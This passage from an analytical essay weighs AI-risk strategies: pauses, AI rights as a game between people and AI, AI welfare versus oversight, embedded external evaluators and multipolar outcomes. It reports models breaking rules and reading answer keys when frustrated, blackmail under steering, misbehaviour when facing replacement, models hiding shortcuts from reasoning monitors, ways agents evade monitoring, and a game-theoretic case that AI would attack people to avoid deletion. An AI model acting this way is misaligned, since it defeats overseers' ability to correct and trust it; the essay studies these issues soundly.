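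A limit on all computing for AI research would be harder to evade but would also hurt alignment research more. Automated alignment research needs many chips because thousands of AI agents may be running experiments at once. Lifland favours caps on the computing used for AI research and development over Amodei's idea of blocking models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. Anyone designing such a cap has to decide whether alignment experiments count towards it. Counting them lowers f, but exempting them gives companies a reason to describe as much of their work as possible as alignment.

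Chip limits also weaken over time as algorithms improve, and algorithms are much harder to control than hardware. A government can inspect a data centre, but it can't easily tell what algorithms a small group of researchers has devised. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to a hundredth of the computing needed to build dangerous AI, and better algorithms halve that need every year. In less than seven years, the limit would allow training runs large enough to build dangerous AI. To make a pause last longer, governments would have to restrict research on algorithms as well or keep tightening the limit, which would gradually take away the computers that alignment researchers use.

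Export controls on chips slow a country's rivals instead of everyone. A country with a longer lead can pause for longer before anyone overtakes it. Amodei wants the United States to maintain these controls while it negotiates with China over safety, and Mowshowitz supports the three bills that Amodei endorsed for this purpose. The controls could allow a longer national pause but make a worldwide one harder to agree on, since a government may see little reason to cooperate with a country that is deliberately holding it back.

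If a ban restricts research as well as chips, it needs an exemption for alignment, and somebody has to decide what qualifies. That would be difficult for work like RLHF, which was both a safety technique and a way to make chatbots popular. A law could avoid judging researchers' intentions by allowing any experiment on existing models and forbidding the training of stronger ones. Inspectors could enforce that fairly easily, but researchers would have to solve the problems of future systems without access to them. The gains that Bostrom expects from studying those systems directly would come only after the pause ended.

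Governments could instead allow a few stronger models for supervised study. Carlsmith contrasts "red-lighting", which halts progress, with "green-lighting", in which some authority approves further steps once they are safe enough. Combining the two internationally would be difficult. Countries that didn't trust one another would have to evaluate the same systems, perhaps by sharing secret algorithms, and the project might concentrate control of the most powerful AI among very few people. Countries could agree to halt first and work out the rest later, but Carlsmith warns that if the halt were leaky or short, questions about research and approval would soon become urgent.

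A badly chosen exemption could be worse for alignment than no exemption. Bostrom considers a pause that exempts national security work. AI development would then move from companies to the military, where it might become more secretive and more destructive, and alignment research might be less competent. Progress towards dangerous AI would continue while civilian safety researchers were idle, and that combination makes f + α fall below 1.

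The motive for a ban affects which research it allows. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that if labour movements imposed a ban to protect jobs, alignment research might stall for decades. People might stigmatise or even forbid it, for fear that it would lead to systems that replace workers. They also describe a much better possible outcome, in which labour movements distinguish alignment research from capability research, so alignment improves while the most capable AI stays frozen until people can safely lift the ban.

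The pessimistic version seems more likely where the research makes AI more dependable. Employers have reason not to replace workers with an unreliable agent, and fixing its faults removes that reason. A trade union could understand the difference between alignment and capability research and still oppose both, though it would have less reason to object to work on detecting deception or shutting systems down. By contrast, governments that imposed a ban for fear of extinction would have a direct interest in alignment research, since it might one day make the ban unnecessary.

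Not every supporter of a pause would want it to end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* grants that a pause without an end date would give people more time for safety research, philosophy and careful policymaking, but warns that calls for regulation may keep growing until a permanent halt becomes a realistic prospect. Bostrom fears the same outcome, because it would deprive people of everything superintelligence could do for them. People who put their hope in restraint would consider a permanent pause a success whatever happened to alignment research, while people who put their hope in alignment would consider a pause successful only if researchers learned enough for it to end. Both groups can campaign for the same pause, but they will disagree about which research to exempt and what evidence should be enough to lift it.

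## Where alignment and oversight pull in different directions

Suppose neither scientific barriers nor a ban stops companies from building extremely powerful AI. Humanity then survives if AI systems have no reason to destroy it, or if people catch and disable the systems that do. People can work towards both, though some of the work conflicts. Overseers watch AI systems, deceive them in tests and switch them off, but someone who hopes AI will choose to coexist with people may want to make and keep promises to those same systems.

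The alignment fan and the restraint fan nearly agree about this trade. Under the formula for the risk of doom, the alignment fan should accept losing up to 1.2 points of oversight for each point of alignment gained, and the restraint fan up to about 1.1, because both consider the alignment story more likely than the oversight story. So the dispute is mostly about how much safer AI would become if people treated it well, and how much control they would give up by doing so.

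### What would make AI leave people alone

In the alignment story, AI can be indifferent to people, so long as it gains nothing by destroying them. But Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this indifference would last. If a company built a brilliant AI that ignored everyone and studied mathematics, the company would earn nothing from it and would go back to working on one it could exploit. Companies also want AI workers that promote their employer's success, often at a competitor's expense, so commercial training tends to produce AI goals that conflict with some people's goals.

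AI could come into conflict with people over resources or control. Investing in space would ease competition for resources, and some planets might suit people but not machines. But expanding into space is a remote prospect for AI that runs in data centres on Earth, and extra territory would not stop a company from deleting it. Treating AI systems as partners and giving them rights would address the conflict over control, and governments could do it much sooner.

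### A game between people and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that current law pushes people and AI towards war. Goldstein also co-wrote the paper on survival stories. They consider AI of roughly human ability that can carry out long-term plans and has goals that partly conflict with ours. The law treats such an AI as its owner's property, so the owner can replace it with one that better shares the owner's goals. For example, a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would prefer one that shares 80%. The AI can't pursue its current goals if the company deletes or retrains it, so it has a reason to attack first.

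In the game, each side can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking includes shutting AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For AI, it includes anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. The exact payoffs are arbitrary, but the argument depends on how they compare.

| | People attack | People ignore AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
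| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. AI does better by attacking whatever people do, and the same is true for people. Mutual attack is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. But both would get three times as much if neither attacked.

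Threats of punishment don't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also think that protecting AI from deletion would be too fragile a solution. Suppose a one-sided attack on AI were worth 5,000 to people, and the law made them leave AI 1,500 of that. AI would then do better by obeying (1,500) than by fighting (1,000), and people would do better by exploiting it (3,500) than by ignoring it (3,000), so the arrangement would be stable. But if the attack were worth only 3,999, no such transfer would work, because people would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep AI from fighting and would be left with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. Whatever the numbers, people would be tempted to withdraw a protection that cost them money.

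Rights to make contracts, own property and sue are more promising because trade makes both sides richer. A company might give an AI computing time in exchange for designing a vaccine, and a court could enforce the deal. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because the destroyed side could not sue. Small deals don't have that problem, and their gains add up. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got by attacking.

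Mutual attack is still an equilibrium in this new game, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Rights make peace worthwhile only if each side trusts the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant AI rights early, while AI is still weak enough for people to exploit it safely. People would be giving up that advantage, so granting rights then would be better evidence of what they intend.

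### Whether trade would keep the peace

The game ignores discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that peace needed more trades to win, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. The result is the same if each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last. An AI that expects its owner to replace it next year therefore has little reason to value trade over the next century.

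The game also gives an attacker the same total no matter how much it has already earned. In the article's three-round example, trading yields 4 a round, for a total of 12, and attacking yields 10, so trading is the better choice. But an AI that traded twice and then attacked might keep the 8 it had earned and gain 10 more. If so, past trade does nothing to preserve peace, which lasts only if each side expects future trade to be worth more than an attack.

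This makes it more worrying that rights could strengthen a dangerous AI, which might save its earnings until it could win a war. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to AI that people can easily control, or to AI that can destroy humanity while losing almost nothing itself. For AI between those extremes, their model predicts war if AI has no rights, so at worst rights would postpone it. They accept that a postponed war could be worse if AI used the time to become unbeatable.

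The strength of this reply depends on how likely war would be without rights. Suppose people have a 50% chance of losing a war fought now and a 90% chance of losing one fought after AI has grown rich, and that rights reduce the chance of war to 40% but delay any war until then. Rights would lower people's overall chance of losing a war from 50% to 36% if war was otherwise certain, but raise it from 30% to 36% if war was otherwise only 60% likely.

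Salib and Goldstein would try to keep AI from growing too strong by attaching duties to its rights. An AI system would need human oversight to improve its own abilities, and it could not spend its money on weapons or political influence. It might also have to report how it used its computing power and share copies of its weights. They would deny AI any general right to privacy or to reproduce, since it could copy itself easily.

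The proposal for AI rights therefore needs a good deal of oversight. Even an imperfect off-switch helps, because a switch that might work makes war riskier for AI. Keeping it in reserve discourages an attack, but if owners use it whenever they prefer a newer model, they give AI a reason to attack. A supporter of AI rights can consistently want both excellent tools for disabling AI and strict rules about when to use them.

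AI rights are hard to make both credible and reversible. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting them too early would not be very dangerous, because if AI did something terrible, people would unite to override them. But AI could foresee this, and the more easily people can revoke its rights, the less reason it has to rely on those rights.

Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that even AI better than people at everything would pay them to do less valuable tasks, so that it could spend its own time on more valuable ones. They acknowledge that this could fail if people and AI needed the same scarce input. If energy were scarce, for example, the energy needed to keep people alive might be worth more to AI than their work.

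### Rivalry without destruction

Salib and Goldstein assume that each side would fight for total victory. Svarc doubts that conflicting goals have to lead that far. States favour their own citizens over foreigners and maintain armies when no war threatens, but those facts alone don't show that states will destroy humanity. Concluding that AI will do so would require a concrete account of how competition turns into destruction.

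The usual argument is that AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Svarc answers that wanting some power is different from always wanting more. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but pursuing more may not be in his interest. Powerful AI might also want to defer to people, avoid violence or follow accepted procedures, and might weigh those aims against gaining more power.

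Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic but point out that fear of retaliation helps keep the peace between states. This deterrence works only when the two sides have roughly comparable power, and people may be unable to deter vastly stronger AI. They add that over thousands of years, states might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

AI and people can both have reason to keep the peace even when their power is unequal. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each should then accept any peaceful share above 40%. If AI instead had a 95% chance of winning, it should accept anything above 76%, and people should accept anything above 4%. The two sides would still have 20% to bargain over, but people would get a much worse deal. Peace loses its advantage only when AI would lose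 almost nothing by going to war. A more immediate danger is that AI will agree to a deal, grow stronger and then break it.

Someone persuaded by Svarc can accept fairly imperfect alignment and put more effort into institutions that settle disputes. If the reply is more persuasive, timing matters, because people need to reach a settlement while they can still seriously harm AI, and they have reason to preserve that ability. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that could cripple production of advanced AI chips, which would hurt AI much more than people. However, somebody might trigger it by mistake, and an AI planning an attack would presumably try to disable it first.

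Drawing on separate work by Goldstein, Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that rivalry is most likely to become destructive when people constantly destroy and replace AI, take what it produces and frustrate most of its goals. The danger depends on how likely AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen.

People have the most control over how they treat AI. As an invented example, suppose AI has an 80% chance of seeking power, and that power-seeking AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if people treat it badly and a 5% chance otherwise. If the chance of bad treatment is 50%, the overall risk is 10%. Halving the chance of bad treatment lowers the risk to 7%. Better treatment would not lower the risk if it made no difference to how a power-seeking AI behaved.

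### Treating AI well while keeping watch over it

Some researchers worry on moral grounds about how people treat AI, because AI systems may have interests of their own and may even be able to suffer. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Long, Sebo and Sims argue that this concern can conflict with standard safety practice. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of the field, calls their argument the sharpest conceptual contribution of the recent literature. Confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown are standard tools of oversight, and *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that earlier work on AI welfare identified all four as apparent harms. *AI Welfare Risks* adds reinforcement learning and restrictions on behaviour, so the concern extends to much of ordinary AI training.

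*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes avoiding the moral problem by building AI that isn't conscious. Developers could then reset its memory, retire it and put it through unpleasant tests without wronging it. But the strategic problem would remain. In Salib and Goldstein's game, AI attacks people to protect its goals, and it would have the same reason to do so even if it felt nothing.

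Early evidence suggests that how a model is treated affects its behaviour. When Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, the model expressed more frustration and broke more rules, and the rate at which it read the answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Training the model on its own narrated solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking. The researchers call such states "functional welfare", meaning that they influence the model somewhat as moods influence people, whether or not it feels anything.

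Jhaveri and colleagues call their results preliminary. They also cite larger effects from steering, a technique in which researchers directly alter a model's internal activity. In one test, steering a model towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. States that arise without steering are weaker, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary mistreatment would have a similarly large effect.

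Concern for welfare could still improve oversight. Most tests use a fresh copy of a model, which may behave well until a long task starts to go wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues recommend also testing models after a history of success or failure. But testers would then have to deliberately frustrate the model, which someone worried about its welfare would want to avoid.

Deceptive tests are probably the hardest practice to reconcile with partnership. To find out what a model would do if it could escape, testers have to make it believe it can. But a company that routinely lies to its models will struggle to make them a credible offer. Deception can also be bad for safety. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude mostly assumed the real systems it was attacking were part of an exercise. A company might limit the damage by reserving one kind of message for promises it intends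 to keep, and forbidding testers to imitate it.

Monitoring is easier to reconcile with rights. Salib and Goldstein would make disclosure a condition of doing business as an AI, just as companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their finances. Research into what happens inside a model could also serve both aims, since the same tools might reveal a hidden plan or a state resembling distress. *Understand, align, cooperate* argues that many of the best measures for protecting AI systems also protect people, and that dwelling on the conflicts could lead researchers to overlook such measures.

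Concern for AI welfare could weaken oversight if AI systems came to share it. Overseers often use one model to check another, as in scalable oversight, and a model that regarded shutdown as a harm might shield the system it was supposed to watch. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* stresses that nobody has yet shown a link between such concern and shielding in current models. If researchers find one, they will have a reason not to train AI monitors to care about other AI systems. Treating AI systems better might also help, because a monitor would have less to protect them from.

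### Suspending AI instead of deleting it

Several prominent people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, have warned that AI rights could make it harder to switch AIs off. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law could accommodate both AI rights and an off-switch. Governments already quarantine people, commit them to hospital against their will and detain them before trial, even though those people have rights. A government could similarly suspend a dangerous AI, store its weights and current state, and review the decision periodically. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify, but Alexander and Simon think suspension would be enough in almost every case that matters for safety.

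They do not think present AI systems qualify as persons, and they don't recommend building any that would. They offer their proposal as a fallback to a ban on such systems. They also argue that a cooperative AI with rights may be easier to switch off than a hostile one without them, even if those rights add more procedure.

An AI has less reason to resist suspension than deletion, but only if it has a real prospect of running again. If people never restart a suspended system, it achieves no more than a deleted one, and they will understandably hesitate to restart a system that has already proved dangerous. Training agents to be indifferent to shutdown would avoid this problem but impose a safety tax.

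Anthropic has taken some steps in the same direction. In August 2025 it enabled two of its Claude models to end conversations with persistently abusive users. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them, but it did not promise to grant requests made in the interviews. Safety was one reason for these commitments, since some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

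*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) treats Anthropic's work as evidence that a company can take precautions without first settling whether AI is conscious. It also argues that moral consideration is compatible with interrupting and correcting AI, and recommends that researchers use reversible edits where they can. It warns researchers not to give AI systems an incentive to display distress or argue for their own preservation. Such an incentive could cause a policy meant to protect AI that suffers to reward systems for complaining effectively.

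These measures cost little, and AI systems remain the property of their owners. A stored model isn't pursuing any goals, so the promise to store it removes only part of the motive for conflict in Salib and Goldstein's game. Companies still routinely replace models. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI announced it was retiring GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT.

Giving AI contract and property rights would require new laws, but MINT reports that some American states have instead moved to ban AI personhood. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, records the view that people are unlikely to make sacrifices to give AI rights unless they themselves benefit. If that is right, even someone who cares mainly about AI welfare should argue for rights on grounds of human safety.

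### Punishing a model for what it reveals

Alignment and oversight can also conflict during training. A penalty for bad behaviour may teach a model to behave better or just to hide what it does. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of bad behaviour.

Google described an accidental experiment of this kind in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought the training worked much better than it did.

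A model penalised for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning can stop taking them, or keep taking them without writing about them. If a shortcut still earns a reward for finishing the task, hiding it may earn the model more than giving it up. Google gives this case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The reasoning is most useful to overseers when the model gains nothing by disguising it.

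Penalizing a model's reasoning might improve its behaviour and still make it more dangerous. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning, and overseers catch only those it mentions, so 10 go uncaught. If the penalty leads it to take 60 shortcuts and mention 30, it misbehaves less, but 30 go uncaught. That could be an improvement if every shortcut does a little harm whether or not anyone notices, but it is a bad result if the main danger is a rare shortcut that would be catastrophic unless somebody stopped it.

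Google's policy also has a drawback, because developers have to tolerate models that openly describe misbehaviour. They can still penalise shortcuts they find by checking the model's work, which is safer than penalising the reasoning but favours shortcuts that the checks miss. Developers may therefore want to keep some monitors out of training and use them only to discover what is going wrong.

The same problem could arise if developers tried to train frustration out of their models. In the Gemma experiment, rule-breaking fell along with frustration, which suggests the training did more than suppress complaints. A cruder penalty might only have reduced the complaints. If a model stops objecting to a task because developers punish objections, overseers lose a warning, and anyone hoping to bargain with AI loses a way to learn what it wants.

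## Choosing priorities without knowing which story is true

Few people are sure enough of one survival story to ignore the other three. Someone who finds several of them plausible can put all their effort where it seems to do the most good, spread it across several stories, or look for measures that help under most stories and do no harm under any.

### One bet or several

Focusing on a single story makes sense when the tenth percentage point added to its chance of being true takes no more effort than the first. The alignment fan gives the four stories, in order, chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which makes the risk of doom 21.6%. Raising the chance of alignment by ten points would cut that risk to about 17.3%, while raising alignment and oversight by five points each would cut it only to 17.8%.

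Spreading effort is better when returns diminish quickly. Suppose the first half of a budget adds five points to whichever story it goes to, but the second half adds only two more if spent on the same story. Spending everything on alignment would leave the alignment fan's risk at about 18.6%, while splitting the money between alignment and oversight would leave it at 17.8%. A government may well face diminishing returns, because it can hire most of the good researchers in a small field and still have money left. A single researcher won't, and can reasonably focus on one story even if the field as a whole should spread its effort.

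Uncertainty about the probabilities doesn't by itself justify spreading effort across several priorities. Someone who thinks the alignment fan and the restraint fan are equally likely to be right can average their results. Adding five points to alignment would then cut the risk of doom by about 2.6 points, compared with 2.4 for restraint, 2.2 for oversight and 1.9 for a technical plateau. Alignment still comes first, but a small difference in cost would change the order.

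Some doubt is too deep to handle by averaging over the stories. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, distinguishes risk from uncertainty and argues that a person who is indifferent between the possibilities should put the risk of doom higher than it first appears, because of how the layers are related. For example, someone with no idea what will happen might give each layer an even chance, which makes the risk 6.25%, or might treat the four stories and destruction as five equally likely outcomes, which makes it 20%. Adding a percentage point to a layer's chance of working if the earlier ones fail reduces the risk equally for every layer on the first approach, but 1.6 times as much for oversight as for technical plateau on the second. Complete ignorance therefore doesn't by itself justify treating the stories equally.

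A measure that helps some stories and harms none avoids this problem, since it lowers the risk of doom whatever the probabilities are, but its effect may be small. If a law on incident reporting added one point each to restraint, alignment and oversight, it would cut the risk by about 1.0 points on the alignment fan's estimates and 1.8 on the restraint fan's. That is roughly half what each would gain from five points of their favourite story, so the law is better value if it costs less than half as much as those five points. It also works well when people with different favourites have to agree before anything can happen, as in a legislature. But modest measures that everyone can accept are unlikely to add up to a ban that lasts for thousands of years, and someone who thinks humanity needs one will have to accept more conflict.

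### Seven measures compared

In every column below except the plateau column, "help" means making the story more likely. Nobody can change whether science permits extremely powerful AI, so in the plateau column "help" means reducing the lesser harms that would remain if AI stopped improving.

| Measure | Technical plateau | Restraint | Alignment | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Help | Help | Help | Help |
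| Security of model weights | Help | Help | Neither | Help |
| Outside assessors | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| Readiness to pause | Neither | Help | Help | Help |
| Licensing | Help | Help | Neither | Help |
| Liability | Help | Neither | Neither | Help |
| Better treatment of AI, including rights | Neither | Harm | Help | Harm |

Incident reporting can support restraint, even though companies that learn of faults early will prevent some of the accidents that could lead to a ban. It puts near-accidents on record, and campaigners can use those without anyone being hurt.

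Protecting a model's weights from theft helps restraint because a pause achieves little if a rival can steal the model and carry on. It helps oversight because nobody can reliably switch off a system that has copied itself elsewhere. It could help or hurt alignment, because security stops thieves from removing the training that makes a model behave well but can also keep independent researchers from studying the model.

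The restraint cell for licensing is open to dispute, because Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who want to leverage accidents may have reason to prefer liability. But an authority that can refuse a licence to one model can refuse it to every model above some level of capability, which comes close to a ban. Liability gives no one that power. It can establish publicly that AI caused some harm, but it also discourages accidents, and it is hard to say which effect on restraint is larger. Both licensing and liability reward behaviour that a regulator or court can observe, so they give companies a reason to buy monitoring tools but do little about a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave.

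The two "harm" cells depend on how much better AI systems are treated. If AI systems could own property and make contracts, their business partners would stand to lose from a ban, and strong rights could limit testing and shutdown. Storing the weights of retired models has neither effect, so a modest version of the policy would have no "harm" cells, though it would also do less for alignment.

### Assessors inside the companies

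Outside assessors are rated "help" in every column, and in the autumn of 2026 two companies began to let them in. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The tests also miss what a model does when only the company is using it, such as tampering with its successor's training, and they can't establish whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model.

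Anthropic gave its assessors the wider access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work with access like an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to redact some sensitive material.

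These terms are a real change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but readers had to rely on its goodwill.

Sam Altman had promised employee-level access at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, instead describes a pilot with four organisations, each with its own task:

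- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
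- Transluce, a research group, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short. According to Apollo's account of the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless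 OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

A favourable report is more informative when assessors have wider access. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is breaking a safety commitment, and that assessors never raise a false alarm. If the assessors would discover 80% of breaches, a clean report lowers the outsider's estimate to about 5%. If restricted access means they would discover only 30%, a clean report lowers it only to about 15%.

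People who hope for a technical plateau now have better evidence about whether progress is slowing, and so far it suggests that progress is speeding up. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI's contribution to research accounted for most of the acceleration. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic considered a factor above 2 plausible in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

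Assessors can support restraint by checking whether a company keeps a promise to slow down. Amodei called them the key step in making such promises verifiable. They can also reveal that a company has reached a point where it said it would take more care. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

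Alignment researchers gain a view of the training process, where a model may learn to deceive, and overseers gain an adversarial test of their monitors. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) described several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring and reported that OpenAI was not monitoring any reinforcement learning runs when the testing began.

Redactions limit all these benefits, especially restraint. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the company had removed material from METR's report because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. A rival company or foreign government deciding whether to slow down in return would want to see the removed material.

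Critics also doubt that the assessors are independent. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Embedded assessors also don't act for a government, unlike the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, to whom Amodei had compared them. Funding is another problem, because Anthropic agreed in September to pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic adds in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has yet set standards for what assessors should see or how they should report it.

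These objections support a law that gives assessors permanent access and public money, but they are weak reasons to refuse the present arrangement. The main danger is that the public will treat an assessor's presence as proof of safety. That could weaken support for restraint, in which case the assessors' entry in that column would change from "help" to "harm".

### Using restraint to buy time

Some of the stories' priorities stop conflicting if people pursue them in sequence. Governments or companies could slow AI development, use the time to improve alignment and oversight, and then let development resume. A temporary pause can make survival through alignment or oversight more likely, even though it doesn't meet Cappelen and colleagues' definition of restraint, which has to last for thousands of years.

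Even someone who hopes for a permanent ban may gain from a temporary one. The restraint fan gives a lasting ban a 30% chance, alignment 20%, oversight 10% and the remaining story 5%. Suppose a pause would raise alignment to 30% and oversight to 15%, but use up political support that a lasting ban needs. The restraint fan should still want the pause as long as it leaves the chance of a lasting ban above about 15%.

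The sequence fails if the pause slows safety research as much as it slows dangerous AI. It can also fail when the pause ends, particularly if the restrictions covered the wrong thing. Sterri and Skjelbred consider a ban on using AI but not on researching it. When the ban ended, companies would release all at once the stronger systems they had built during it. Nobody would have found the systems' faults through gradual use, and many more people would lose their jobs at the same time. Sterri and Skjelbred think this could be more dangerous than never having a ban.

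A pause also needs a test for when to end it. Without one, AI companies will say the work is finished as soon as waiting becomes expensive, while people who want a permanent ban will never accept that it is finished. It would be easier to agree on the test before the pause than after companies have lost a year of income.

The order is hard to reverse. If governments try alignment first and turn to a ban only after it fails, businesses and public services may already depend on AI too heavily to give it up. The failure might also be hard to see in time. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats stability among competing powers as necessary for building a world where humans and AI can coexist. It calls the two goals interdependent, however, so governments probably can't finish one before starting the other.

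### Dividing the work

Different groups can also act on different stories at the same time. An engineer who builds monitors isn't necessarily good at drafting treaties, and a union organiser may not be able to help in a laboratory. If each works on what they do best, the field covers more stories than any one group could.

Problems arise when one group's work undoes another's. Suppose one group's project adds five points to oversight and takes five from restraint, and another group's project does the reverse. Each group can be acting sensibly on its own estimates, but the projects cancel out and both budgets are wasted. Both groups would do better to fund incident reporting instead.

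Groups that back different survival stories can often change a project so that it does less harm to another group's plan. If a monitoring tool weakens support for restraint by hiding near-accidents, its makers can agree to publish every attack it stops. Campaigners for a ban can exempt research on detecting deception. Groups can make these deals only if they know what the others are doing, which is the main practical reason to talk to people who back a different story.

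Sterri and Skjelbred's plan for leveraging unemployment, by contrast, needs secrecy because it would be self-defeating if it became known. Its "accelerationists" would hasten automation while its "coalition builders" organised workers against it. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether the two groups could coordinate secretly.

The plan would almost certainly become public. If fifty people knew of it and each had a 2% chance of revealing it in any year, the chance of keeping it secret for five years would be less than 1%. Sterri and Skjelbred have already described it in a journal that union officials can read. They treat the AI safety community as roughly a single agent that follows its strategy perfectly, but nobody in the real community decides how many people should join each side. AI companies also pay people far more to speed up automation than anyone pays them to organise against it.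 A division of labour that its members can announce is much safer, because nobody has to keep a secret and each group can object when another goes too far.

### A balance among many AI systems

The table of measures has no column for the possibility that many powerful AI systems restrain one another. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, allows that some or all of these systems might have goals that conflict with ours. Cappelen and colleagues, in their reply, describe the hopeful version as one in which aligned systems restrain the misaligned ones.

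The reply offers a simple model. Let p be the chance that a superintelligent AI turns out aligned. If there is only one, humanity survives with probability p. If there are many, a share p of them will be aligned. If they bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones will get about a share p of the world's resources, and humanity will survive on that share. When p is 60%, a single AI gives humanity a 60% chance of surviving with all the world's resources, while having many makes it nearly certain that humanity survives with about 60% of them. Anyone averse to risk should prefer having many.

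Cappelen and colleagues point out three weaknesses: the systems might fight, misaligned systems might find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones present, and a safety tax could weaken the aligned systems' bargaining position. They conclude that it is hard to say whether one system or many would be better. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had earlier addressed the related question of how many superintelligent systems to expect.

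The first weakness can be put into numbers. Suppose many systems would fight with probability c, and humanity would survive the fight with probability q. Many systems are then safer than one if

c < (1 − p)/(1 − q)

If p is 60% and q is 20%, many systems are safer than one as long as the chance of a fight is below 50%. If p rises to 90% and q stays at 20%, that chance has to be below 12.5%, so people who are more confident in alignment gain less from having many systems.

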